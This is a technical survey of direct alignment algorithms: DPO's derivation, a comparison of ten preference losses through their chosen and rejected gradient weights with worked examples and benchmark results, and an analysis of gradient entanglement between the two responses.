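# How direct alignment algorithms differ: gradient weights, pairwise and pointwise objectives, and reward scaling

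## Preference pairs, DPO and the losses that followed it

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on judgements about answers. The data usually consist of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and training adjusts the model to reduce a single loss, which measures how badly the model fits those judgements. The best known of these algorithms is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard procedure for making a model helpful in conversation. Dozens of variants followed, and researchers disagree about how much these methods really differ.

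### From imitation to comparison

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

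Here $\pi$ is the model, also called a policy in this literature, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09 and log-probability of about −2.4. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from a large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on narrower data, typically instructions paired with good responses, and each step raises the log-probability of the response in the data. Because the model learns by imitation, somebody has to write or select good responses, and the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

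A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). A person or another model compares the two responses to decide which is chosen. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The comparison is only relative, so the chosen response may be mediocre and the rejected one may be usable. Two datasets appear often in this literature. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise, along with human preferences between pairs of summaries. UltraFeedback contains prompts with answers from several models, rated by a stronger model.

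Rafailov and colleagues tried discarding the rejected responses and fine-tuning only on the chosen ones. On TL;DR, they found no significant improvement over the SFT model they started from. So on that task, at least, the useful information was in the comparison between chosen and rejected responses.

### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF extracts that information in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a number $r(x,y)$ for each response, so that chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. They then let the language model generate responses and use reinforcement learning to push it towards high rewards. Reward alone is a poor target, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, and because a model that chases reward can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty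 for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained model $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they become more different. Beta sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

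This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, reaches in small steps. Write the KL term as an average, divide everything by beta, flip the sign, and let $u(y)$ stand for the product $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The task is now to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(y)}\right]$$

This would itself be a KL divergence if $u$ were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values over all responses do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum,

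$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs that, at the cost of an extra term $-\log Z(x)$ which does not depend on $\pi$ and so does not affect the choice of policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

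The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 88% when beta is 0.5, but only 55% when beta is 5, which is close to the reference policy's 50%.

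Now run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here the log-ratio $h^*(y)$ is the response's log-probability under the optimal policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. So a policy that is optimal for some reward also encodes that reward, apart from the last term. Computing that term is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could give.

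What rescues the derivation is the standard model of preferences, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal policy, ask for the preferences in the data to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

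$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the same log-ratio with the model being trained in place of the optimal policy, so it compares that model with the reference policy on one response. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. Each pair contributes only four log-probabilities. Training uses no reward model, and the model generates no text during it.

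Suppose the reference policy assigns a log-probability of −120 to the chosen response and −100 to the rejected response, and both are the same length. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Later the model assigns −112 and −105. The log-ratios are now +8 and −5, the margin is 13, and with beta at 0.1 the loss has dropped to about 0.24, although the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one. A model that assigned −125 and −118 would have log-ratios of −5 and −18, and therefore the same margin and loss, even though both responses had become less likely than at the start. Two of the complaints below start from these two results.

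The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds and training reaches the true optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) correctly describes the KL constraint as implicitly present through the reference policy, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the constraint binds only at the optimal solution, not during training. Real training runs use finite data and stop early, so it seems fair to treat the derivation as the reason for the loss's form, but as fairly weak evidence about what a model trained with it will be like.

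The model that produced the responses in a dataset is sometimes unavailable to serve as the reference policy. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. They did this for their dialogue experiments, starting from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

### Why the variants multiplied

In early tests on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO summaries beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO still took some months to catch on. According to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, people first had to find suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates, and widespread use began with the model Zephyr-β in October 2023.

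After DPO, new losses were easy to try because the DPO loss takes a few lines of code and runs on a fixed dataset. A variant often changes only one of those lines. Most variants were proposed to address a specific criticism of DPO.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) was motivated by overfitting. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a response that judges always prefer to its rival. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this preference only as an infinite difference in reward, which overwhelms the KL penalty at any value of beta, so the optimal policy gives the rival a probability of zero. Unanimous preferences may be rare in the population, but they are common in small samples. If 80% of people would prefer one answer and the dataset records only one judgment, the observed rate is either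 100% or 0%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less because in practice the reward model underfits and never gets near infinite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *KTO*, needs only a good-or-bad label on each answer. Such labels are abundant, whereas preference pairs are scarce and expensive. The loss is named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it. The researchers expected the labels to give a weaker signal, which a larger volume of data would make up for. To their surprise, KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data, with the pairs split into single examples, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

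In *SimPO* (Simple Preference Optimization), Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) object to DPO's reference policy because it requires extra memory and computation and is not used when the model later generates text. A DPO-trained model can therefore satisfy its loss while still assigning the rejected response a higher probability, as in the first half of the worked example. They report that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. The memory objection is weaker because, as Lambert points out, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once in advance and store them.

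ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference learning into one stage, with no reference policy. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) was developed for machine translation, where imitating reference translations limits a model to their quality, and where DPO's second model made training slow and memory-hungry. It drops the reference policy and keeps an SFT term alongside the pairwise loss. DPOP (DPO-Positive) addresses the problem in the second half of the worked example, where the loss improves while the chosen response becomes less likely. It adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference policy.

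These complaints concern different things. IPO's is about what happens at the optimum, KTO's is about which data exist, ORPO's is about the number of training stages, and DPOP's is about what happens during training. A loss can fix the problem it was designed for and still produce a model that is indistinguishable in use from a DPO model.

### Two claims about sameness

When people say that all these methods are "basically the same", they may mean either of two things.

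They may mean that the losses share one form. On this view, the formulas are versions of a common template, and each new method changes one part of it. Raheja and Pochhi's recent survey, for example, reduces the field to choices of preference model, how to restrain the policy, and data. Algebra can mostly settle whether the losses share a form, though a template loose enough to fit everything would not be very informative.

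Or they may mean that the trained models behave alike. Lambert comes close to this when he calls the algorithm "far less important" than the starting model and the training data. Only experiments can test this claim. It is independent of the claim about formulas, because one template with different settings can produce quite different models, and losses whose formulas have nothing in common might still lead to similar scores.

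Most of those scores come from two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against its own. The length-controlled win rate is the share of wins after correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses 500 harder, mostly technical questions and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

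The published results seem to count against the claim that the models behave alike. Meng and colleagues compared nine losses in four setups. In one setup, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model Mistral themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback. Length-controlled win rates ranged from 9.8% for CPO to 21.5% for SimPO, with DPO at 15.1%. The spread is wide, but the comparison comes from SimPO's inventors.

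The same table also supports Lambert's claim. DPO rose from 15.1% to 26.8% when the setup changed to an off-the-shelf, instruction-tuned Mistral that generated fresh responses for the preference pairs. That 11.7-point gain equals the gap between the best and worst losses in the first setup. The ranking of the losses also changed. CPO, which was last on AlpacaEval 2 in the first setup, came first on Arena-Hard in the second, with 22.6% against SimPO's 21.0%.

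Such tables are also hard to read because the results depend on tuning and model size. Meng and colleagues call tuning crucial for all of these methods, and several later comparisons report that well-tuned variants score close together. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of different sizes with DPO and three other methods, using the same data and settings except for the hyperparameters unique to each method. The two better methods beat the two worse ones by a statistically significant margin only at 13 billion parameters and above. Below that size, none of the methods gained much over plain SFT. A tie between two losses on a small model may therefore mean only that the model was too small to show a difference.

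## Any preference loss as two weights on two gradients

It is easier to see whether the losses share one form by looking at a single training step than by comparing their formulas. Training changes a model's parameters $\theta$, which are billions of numbers, in small steps. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes with each parameter, so it points in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest. Gradient descent reduces a loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient.

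For one preference pair, the losses in this section depend on the trained model through only two numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses:

$$a_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad a_l=\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Everything else in the formula (the reference policy's log-probabilities, the lengths, the settings) is a constant. The chain rule then splits the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ into two parts:

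$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_w}\nabla a_w+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_l}\nabla a_l$$

Write $d_w=-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a_w$ for the chosen weight and $d_l=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a_l$ for the rejected weight. The descent direction, which is minus the gradient, becomes

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=d_w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-d_l\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

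The first gradient on the right is the direction of an ordinary supervised fine-tuning step on the chosen response. So a preference update is that step scaled by $d_w$, plus a reversed fine-tuning step on the rejected response scaled by $d_l$. The model and the text determine the two gradients, and the loss determines only their weights.

This decomposition holds for any differentiable function of the two log-probabilities, including absurd ones, so we learn little about DPO and its alternatives from the fact that they all fit it. It becomes informative when a particular loss restricts the weights, for instance by forcing them to be equal.

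Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use a narrower template. It applies one function to the chosen log-probability and another to the rejected one, applies a third function to the difference, and optionally adds a term that depends only on the chosen response. Most published losses fit this template. Cal-DPO, discussed below, does not fit as it stands, because it also has a separate penalty on the rejected response. The partial derivatives cover that case without modification.

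### The slope of the loss and the slope of the score

Most losses first turn each log-probability into a score $s$ and then compute the loss from the two scores. Each weight is therefore a product of two slopes:

$$d_w=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_w}\cdot\frac{ds_w}{da_w},\qquad d_l=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_l}\cdot\frac{ds_l}{da_l}$$

The first factor measures how much the loss changes with the score, and the second how much the score changes with the log-probability. DPO's score is the log-ratio, which is the log-probability minus a constant, so its second factor is 1, the same as for a plain log-probability. The reference policy therefore affects the weights only by shifting the scores at which the first factor is evaluated. SimPO's length normalisation and ORPO's log-odds do change the second factor.

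If the loss depends on the scores only through the margin, raising the chosen score slightly has the same effect on the loss as lowering the rejected score by the same amount, so the first factors of the two weights are equal. With log-ratios, the second factors are both 1. Every pairwise objective on log-ratios therefore gives the two responses equal weights, whatever function of the margin it uses. DPO and IPO can differ only in how this shared weight varies with the margin.

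### Overall size and weight ratio

Two weights contain the same information as one overall size and one ratio, and for a single pair the two play quite different roles. Doubling both weights doubles the length of the step and leaves its direction alone. Changing the weight ratio turns the step, towards imitation of the chosen response when the ratio is above 1 and towards suppression of the rejected one when it is below 1. (How far the two probabilities then move is a further question, because both responses share the same parameters.)

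The size of the weights also matters because training averages the gradient over a batch of pairs, so pairs with larger weights have more influence on the direction of the update. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. Its common weight is close to beta when the margin is very negative, half of beta when the margin is zero, and close to zero when the margin is large and positive. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version in which every pair keeps the same weight throughout training, and found that it can make the language model degenerate.

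Multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect under Adam, the usual optimiser for these models. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient magnitudes. Multiplying the loss by a hundred makes both the gradient and the divisor a hundred times larger, so the step barely changes. The overall size of the two weights therefore matters mostly through how it varies from pair to pair and how it changes during training.

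### The weights of ten losses

The table below covers the log-ratio and log-probability losses that recur in the literature, including five that this report has not yet introduced. SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) penalises a pair only until its margin reaches a fixed target. NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) and APO-Zero (a version of Anchored Preference Optimization) score each response separately. Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) combines a DPO-like term with a numerical target for each log-ratio, and SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) uses only numerical targets.

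In the table, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, $m=h_w-h_l$ is the margin between them, and $u=a_w-a_l$ is the margin between the plain log-probabilities. The indicator $I(\cdot)$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\,\sigma(-t)$ is the slope of the logistic function. The developer sets the constants $\lambda$ and $\delta$.

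| Loss | Formula for one pair | Chosen weight $d_w$ | Rejected weight $d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ |
| IPO | $\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{\beta}-2m$ | $\tfrac{1}{\beta}-2m$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\delta-u)-\lambda a_w$ | $I(u<\delta)+\lambda$ | $I(u<\delta)$ |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta u)-\lambda a_w$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta u)+\lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta u)$ |
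| DPOP | $-\log\sigma(q)$, with $q=\beta m-\lambda\max(0,-h_w)$ | $\big(\beta+\lambda I(h_w<0)\big)\sigma(-q)$ | $\beta\sigma(-q)$ |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\sigma(\beta h_w-z)-\lambda_l\sigma(z-\beta h_l)$ | $\lambda_w\beta\sigma'(\beta h_w-z)$ | $\lambda_l\beta\sigma'(\beta h_l-z)$ |
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta h_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_l)$ | $\beta\big(1-\tfrac32\sigma(\beta h_w)\big)$ | $\tfrac12\beta\sigma(\beta h_l)$ |
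| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta h_w)+\sigma(\beta h_l)$ | $\beta\sigma'(\beta h_w)$ | $\beta\sigma'(\beta h_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)+\big(h_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(h_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $\sigma(-m)+\tfrac1\beta-2h_w$ | $\sigma(-m)+\tfrac1\beta+2h_l$ |
| SPPO | $\big(a_w-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\big(a_l+\tfrac1\beta\big)^2$ | $2\big(\tfrac1\beta-a_w\big)$ | $2\big(\tfrac1\beta+a_l\big)$ |

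The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $\sigma(-t)$, so the slope of DPO's loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. The margin rises one for one with the chosen log-probability and falls one for one with the rejected one, which gives DPO's row. IPO's squared loss has slope $2m-1/\beta$, and its margin depends on the two log-probabilities in the same way.

SLiC-HF's hinge has slope −1 in $u$ below the target and 0 above it. CPO replaces the hinge with DPO's logistic function, still without a reference policy. Both losses contain the fine-tuning term $-\lambda a_w$, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the chosen weight and nothing to the rejected one. Once the model has completely separated the two responses, only this term still contributes, so both losses reduce to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response.

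DPOP's extra term lies inside the logistic function. While the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference policy, the term is zero and the loss equals DPO's. When the chosen response is less likely than that ($h_w<0$), $q$ rises with the chosen log-probability at the rate $\beta+\lambda$ and falls with the rejected one at the rate $\beta$, so the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda/\beta$. The term also lowers $q$, which increases both weights.

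For KTO, $z$ is beta times the average KL divergence of the trained model from the reference policy, and the derivation treats $z$ as a constant. The slopes of the logistic terms give the weights. If both $\lambda$s are 1 and $z$ is 0, KTO's loss differs from APO-Zero's only by a constant, because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. The two methods then produce identical updates on paired data, despite their rather different motivations.

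The chosen log-ratio appears in two terms of NCA's loss, with opposite effects. The first term adds $\beta\sigma(-\beta h_w)$ to the chosen weight and the second subtracts $\tfrac12\beta\sigma(\beta h_w)$, which gives the expression in the table. This weight is zero at $\beta h_w=\log 2$ and negative above it. Cal-DPO's squared terms work similarly, with targets of $+1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen log-ratio and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one. SPPO's row follows directly from its two squared terms, written here with plain log-probabilities, as Yuan and colleagues restate them.

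Some signs in these rows differ from those in Yuan and colleagues' table. Their general loss begins with a minus sign, so the functions inside it should be ones that training increases. Their IPO row contains the square without a compensating minus sign, so as written, it would drive the margin away from its target. The chosen term in their SPPO row has the same problem. These look like notation errors, because their appendix writes SPPO as a sum of two squares to be minimised, and that version yields the weights above.

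Their KTO row is more doubtful. As printed, it omits beta, and the sign on its rejected term would push the rejected response's probability up. The table of objectives in Meng and colleagues has the same sign. But Ethayarajh and colleagues describe KTO as maximising the value of outputs, and expect the score of undesirable outputs to become increasingly negative, which requires the opposite sign, which this report uses. Yuan and colleagues also describe KTO's weight ratio as proportional to $\lambda_w/\lambda_l$, which is true only for fixed scores. The two logistic slopes change from pair to pair and over training, so the ratio can change considerably even when both $\lambda$s are constant.

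### One pair under each loss

In the earlier worked example, the reference policy assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the chosen response and −100 to the rejected one. Suppose the model now assigns −115 and −105. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so the margin is 10. The plain log-probability margin is −10, because the chosen response is still less likely than the rejected one. We use a beta of 0.1, with every $\lambda$ equal to 1 and $z$ equal to 0.

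For DPO, $\beta m=1$ and $\sigma(-1)=0.27$, so both weights are 0.027. The simplest loss that scores each response separately is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta h_l)$, with one logistic term per response. Each term contains a log-ratio of size 5 instead of DPO's margin of 10, and $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$, so both weights are 0.038.

| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
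| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1 |
| Separate logistic terms | 0.038 | 0.038 | 1 |
| IPO | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| SLiC-HF | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CPO | 1.073 | 0.073 | 15 |
| DPOP | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1 |
| KTO | 0.024 | 0.024 | 1 |
| NCA | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.35 |
| APO-Zero | 0.024 | 0.024 | 1 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| SPPO | 250 | −190 | −1.3 |

IPO's target margin is $1/(2\beta)=5$ and the actual margin is 10, so both weights are negative and the step pushes the chosen response's probability down and the rejected response's probability up. This is intended, since IPO was a response to overfitting. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, whereas IPO's weight is zero at the target and negative beyond it, which brings the margin back toward the target.

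Both log-ratios happen to be exactly at Cal-DPO's targets, so its squared terms contribute nothing, leaving only a small contribution from the logistic term. NCA still pushes the chosen response up, but weakly. Its weight on the chosen response changes sign at a log-ratio of 6.9, where the response is about a thousand times as likely as under the reference policy.

SPPO's negative rejected weight means the update raises the probability of both responses. This happens because the target for the rejected log-probability is $-1/\beta=-10$, and a response at −105 is far below it. Yuan and colleagues note that their analysis assumes $1/\beta$ is large enough to prevent this. With $1/\beta=1000$, the weights are 2,230 and 1,790, which are both positive and have a ratio of about 1.25. On plain log-probabilities, the ratio is always above 1 when $1/\beta$ is that large. Both log-probabilities are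 negative, so subtracting the chosen one from $1/\beta$ gives more than $1/\beta$, and adding the rejected one gives less.

Many of the ratios of 1 in the table depend on the example's log-ratios, +5 and −5, being symmetric about zero, which gives equal weights in losses with separate, matching terms. If both log-ratios fall by 10, to −5 and −15, DPO's weights stay at 0.027, but the separate logistic terms give 0.062 and 0.018. DPOP's penalty also becomes active, and with its $\lambda$ set to 0.1 to match beta, its weights become 0.076 and 0.038. At the original log-ratios, raising $z$ from 0 to 1 changes KTO's weights to 0.024 and 0.015, a ratio of 1.6, even with both $\lambda$s still equal.

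Comparing the losses at a shared beta of 0.1 is also not like-for-like. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight losses separately in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback data, the best beta was 0.003 for DPO and APO-Zero, 0.001 for IPO, and 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO. At 0.001, IPO's target margin is 500. A margin of 10 is far below that, so the update points in the normal direction, with weights of 980. At 0.0003, NCA's chosen weight would not change sign until the log-ratio reached about 2,300. The reversals in the example follow from the formulas, but they may rarely or never occur in a tuned run.

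The raw size of the weights means little, as the same tuned settings show. At the start of training the margin is zero, so DPO's weights are $\beta/2=0.0015$ and IPO's are $1/\beta=1000$, more than 600,000 times as large. Yet Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same best learning rate, one millionth, for both losses. It was the highest rate they tried for this stage, so the true optima may differ somewhat, but hardly by that much. They used Adam and scaled down any gradient whose length exceeded 2, which probably happened at almost every step with IPO's weights.

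### An earlier comparison by gradients

*A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) had already compared losses in this way, using losses with more varied origins. It covered DPO and two methods that did not come from RLHF. Unlikelihood training, designed to stop models repeating themselves, adds a reward for assigning low probability to each bad token. ExMATE (exponential maximizing average treatment effect) was developed in work on dialogue to make a model's replies depend more on what the other speaker had just said.

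Both add a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Let $\kappa$ be the strength of the penalty and $T$ the number of tokens, assuming for simplicity that both responses have the same length. Then the ExMATE loss is

$$-\frac{a_w}{T}+\kappa\,g,\qquad g=e^{a_l/T}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. Its weights are $d_w=1/T$ and $d_l=\kappa g/T$, and its weight ratio is $1/(\kappa g)$. The chosen weight is constant, exactly as in fine-tuning, and the rejected weight fades as the rejected tokens become unlikely. Unlikelihood training depends on individual token probabilities, so no single rejected weight describes it. A rejected token with probability $p$ gets the weight $\kappa p/\big(T(1-p)\big)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

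Tuan and Wang print a slightly different ExMATE gradient because their derivation mishandles the exponential, which puts the probability of the whole response where $g$ should be. For a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token, $g$ is 0.37, while the probability of the whole response is about $10^{-43}$. The printed formula would therefore give long rejected responses almost no weight. Most of their analysis concerns single tokens, where the error matters little.

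That analysis predicts that the methods stop at different points. Where the two responses have different tokens, all three methods raise the probability of the chosen token and lower that of the rejected one. DPO mostly moves probability from the rejected token to the chosen one, and its gradient fades once the rejected response is unlikely enough, because the same shrinking factor multiplies both weights. ExMATE and unlikelihood training keep raising the chosen token's probability until it reaches 1, taking probability from the rest of the vocabulary.

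Tuan and Wang tested the three methods on two datasets and tuned each one's strength parameter over five values. They measured perplexity on the good examples, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the tokens in those examples. They also measured agility, the probability of the good example minus the probability of the bad one.

CausalDialogue contains conversations in which the good and bad examples have the same reply and differ only slightly in the preceding context. The model should assign the reply a higher probability after the right context than after the wrong one. Tuan and Wang trained T5 models with 60 million to 738 million parameters for five epochs. DPO learned practically nothing, with high perplexity and zero agility. Unlikelihood training improved agility but had higher perplexity than plain fine-tuning, and ExMATE did better than fine-tuning on both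 measures.

The two-weight formula explains DPO's failure. The two gradients are nearly identical because they come from the same reply in nearly identical contexts. DPO subtracts one from the other with equal weights, so they almost cancel, however large the weights are. ExMATE's weights are generally unequal, so part of the fine-tuning step remains after the subtraction.

It is also a harsh test for DPO, because the derivation of DPO's loss assumes that both responses answer the same prompt, and in CausalDialogue the prompts differ. Tuan and Wang attribute the failure to the tiny difference between the probabilities of the two examples, which is below $10^{-26}$ on this dataset. That explanation seems less convincing, because whole-response probabilities are products of many small numbers, so their differences are tiny for almost any pair of long replies. DPO's weights also depend on ratios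 of probabilities.

The second dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, consists of dialogues that end in a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, the kind of data DPO was designed for. Tuan and Wang trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on it for one epoch. At the smaller size, DPO reached the highest agility by a wide margin, but with considerably worse perplexity. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-highest agility, though its agility was only slightly above that of the remaining methods.

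GPT-4 then chose between responses from the 2.8-billion-parameter models, and human annotators given the same task agreed with it closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84). ExMATE beat DPO by 47% to 40% when DPO started from the pretrained model. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, as it usually does, ExMATE alone lost narrowly, by 32% to 36%. The best recipe replaced supervised fine-tuning with ExMATE and then ran DPO, and it beat the standard sequence by 56% to 38%. This suggests that the two kinds of update work better together than as substitutes for each other, at least for a small model on one dataset.

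A sweep over the strength parameters on the same model shows how changing the weight ratio differs from changing the weights' overall size. Tuan and Wang call the parameter beta in all three methods, but in ExMATE it is the $\kappa$ above, which multiplies only the rejected weight. Raising $\kappa$ increased agility and lowered the probability of the good examples, as expected from a falling weight ratio. DPO's beta enters both weights equally, so their ratio stays at 1. Raising DPO's beta reduced agility, and the good examples lost less of their probability.

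## What one update does to the two likelihoods

The likelihoods of the two responses depend on the same model parameters, so lowering the rejected response's likelihood often lowers the chosen one's too. Yuan and colleagues worked out when this effect outweighs the part of the update that raises the chosen response's likelihood.

### The change in each log-probability

Write $v_w$ and $v_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by

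$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(d_w v_w-d_l v_l)$$

If the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, or squared norm. This first-order approximation gives

$$\Delta a_w\approx\eta\,\big(d_w\|v_w\|^2-d_l\,v_w\!\cdot v_l\big)$$

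$$\Delta a_l\approx\eta\,\big(d_w\,v_w\!\cdot v_l-d_l\|v_l\|^2\big)$$

In the first line, $d_w\|v_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of the push on the chosen response, and it raises that response's probability whenever the chosen weight $d_w$ is positive. The other term is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down. When the inner product $v_w\cdot v_l$ is positive, a step that makes one response less likely also tends to make the other less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

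The inner product equals the product of the two gradients' norms and the cosine of the angle between them. On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 under nine different losses. Such high values are not very surprising, since the two responses answer the same prompt and often share many words. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that leaving frequent tokens out of the response scores lowered the average cosine at every DPO checkpoint sampled, but it does not present masking as a general solution to entanglement.

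### Three outcomes, and a pair that shows them

Suppose that both weights and the inner product are positive, and let $r=d_w/d_l$ be the weight ratio. Then the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely exactly when

$$\frac{v_w\cdot v_l}{\|v_w\|^2}\;<\;r\;<\;\frac{\|v_l\|^2}{v_w\cdot v_l}$$

Below the lower threshold, both responses become less likely. Above the upper one, both become more likely. The worst combination, with the chosen response falling and the rejected one rising, would need a ratio below the lower threshold and above the upper threshold at once. That cannot happen, because the square of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two squared norms. (If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive weights move both responses the right way.)

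Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive the same thresholds by treating training as a continuous flow, and call the interval between them the disentanglement band. The upper threshold is the lower one divided by the squared cosine, so the band narrows as the gradients become more aligned. The upper threshold is four times the lower one at a cosine of 0.5, but only 1.23 times at 0.9. On a logarithmic scale, the band is centred at $\|v_l\|/\|v_w\|$.

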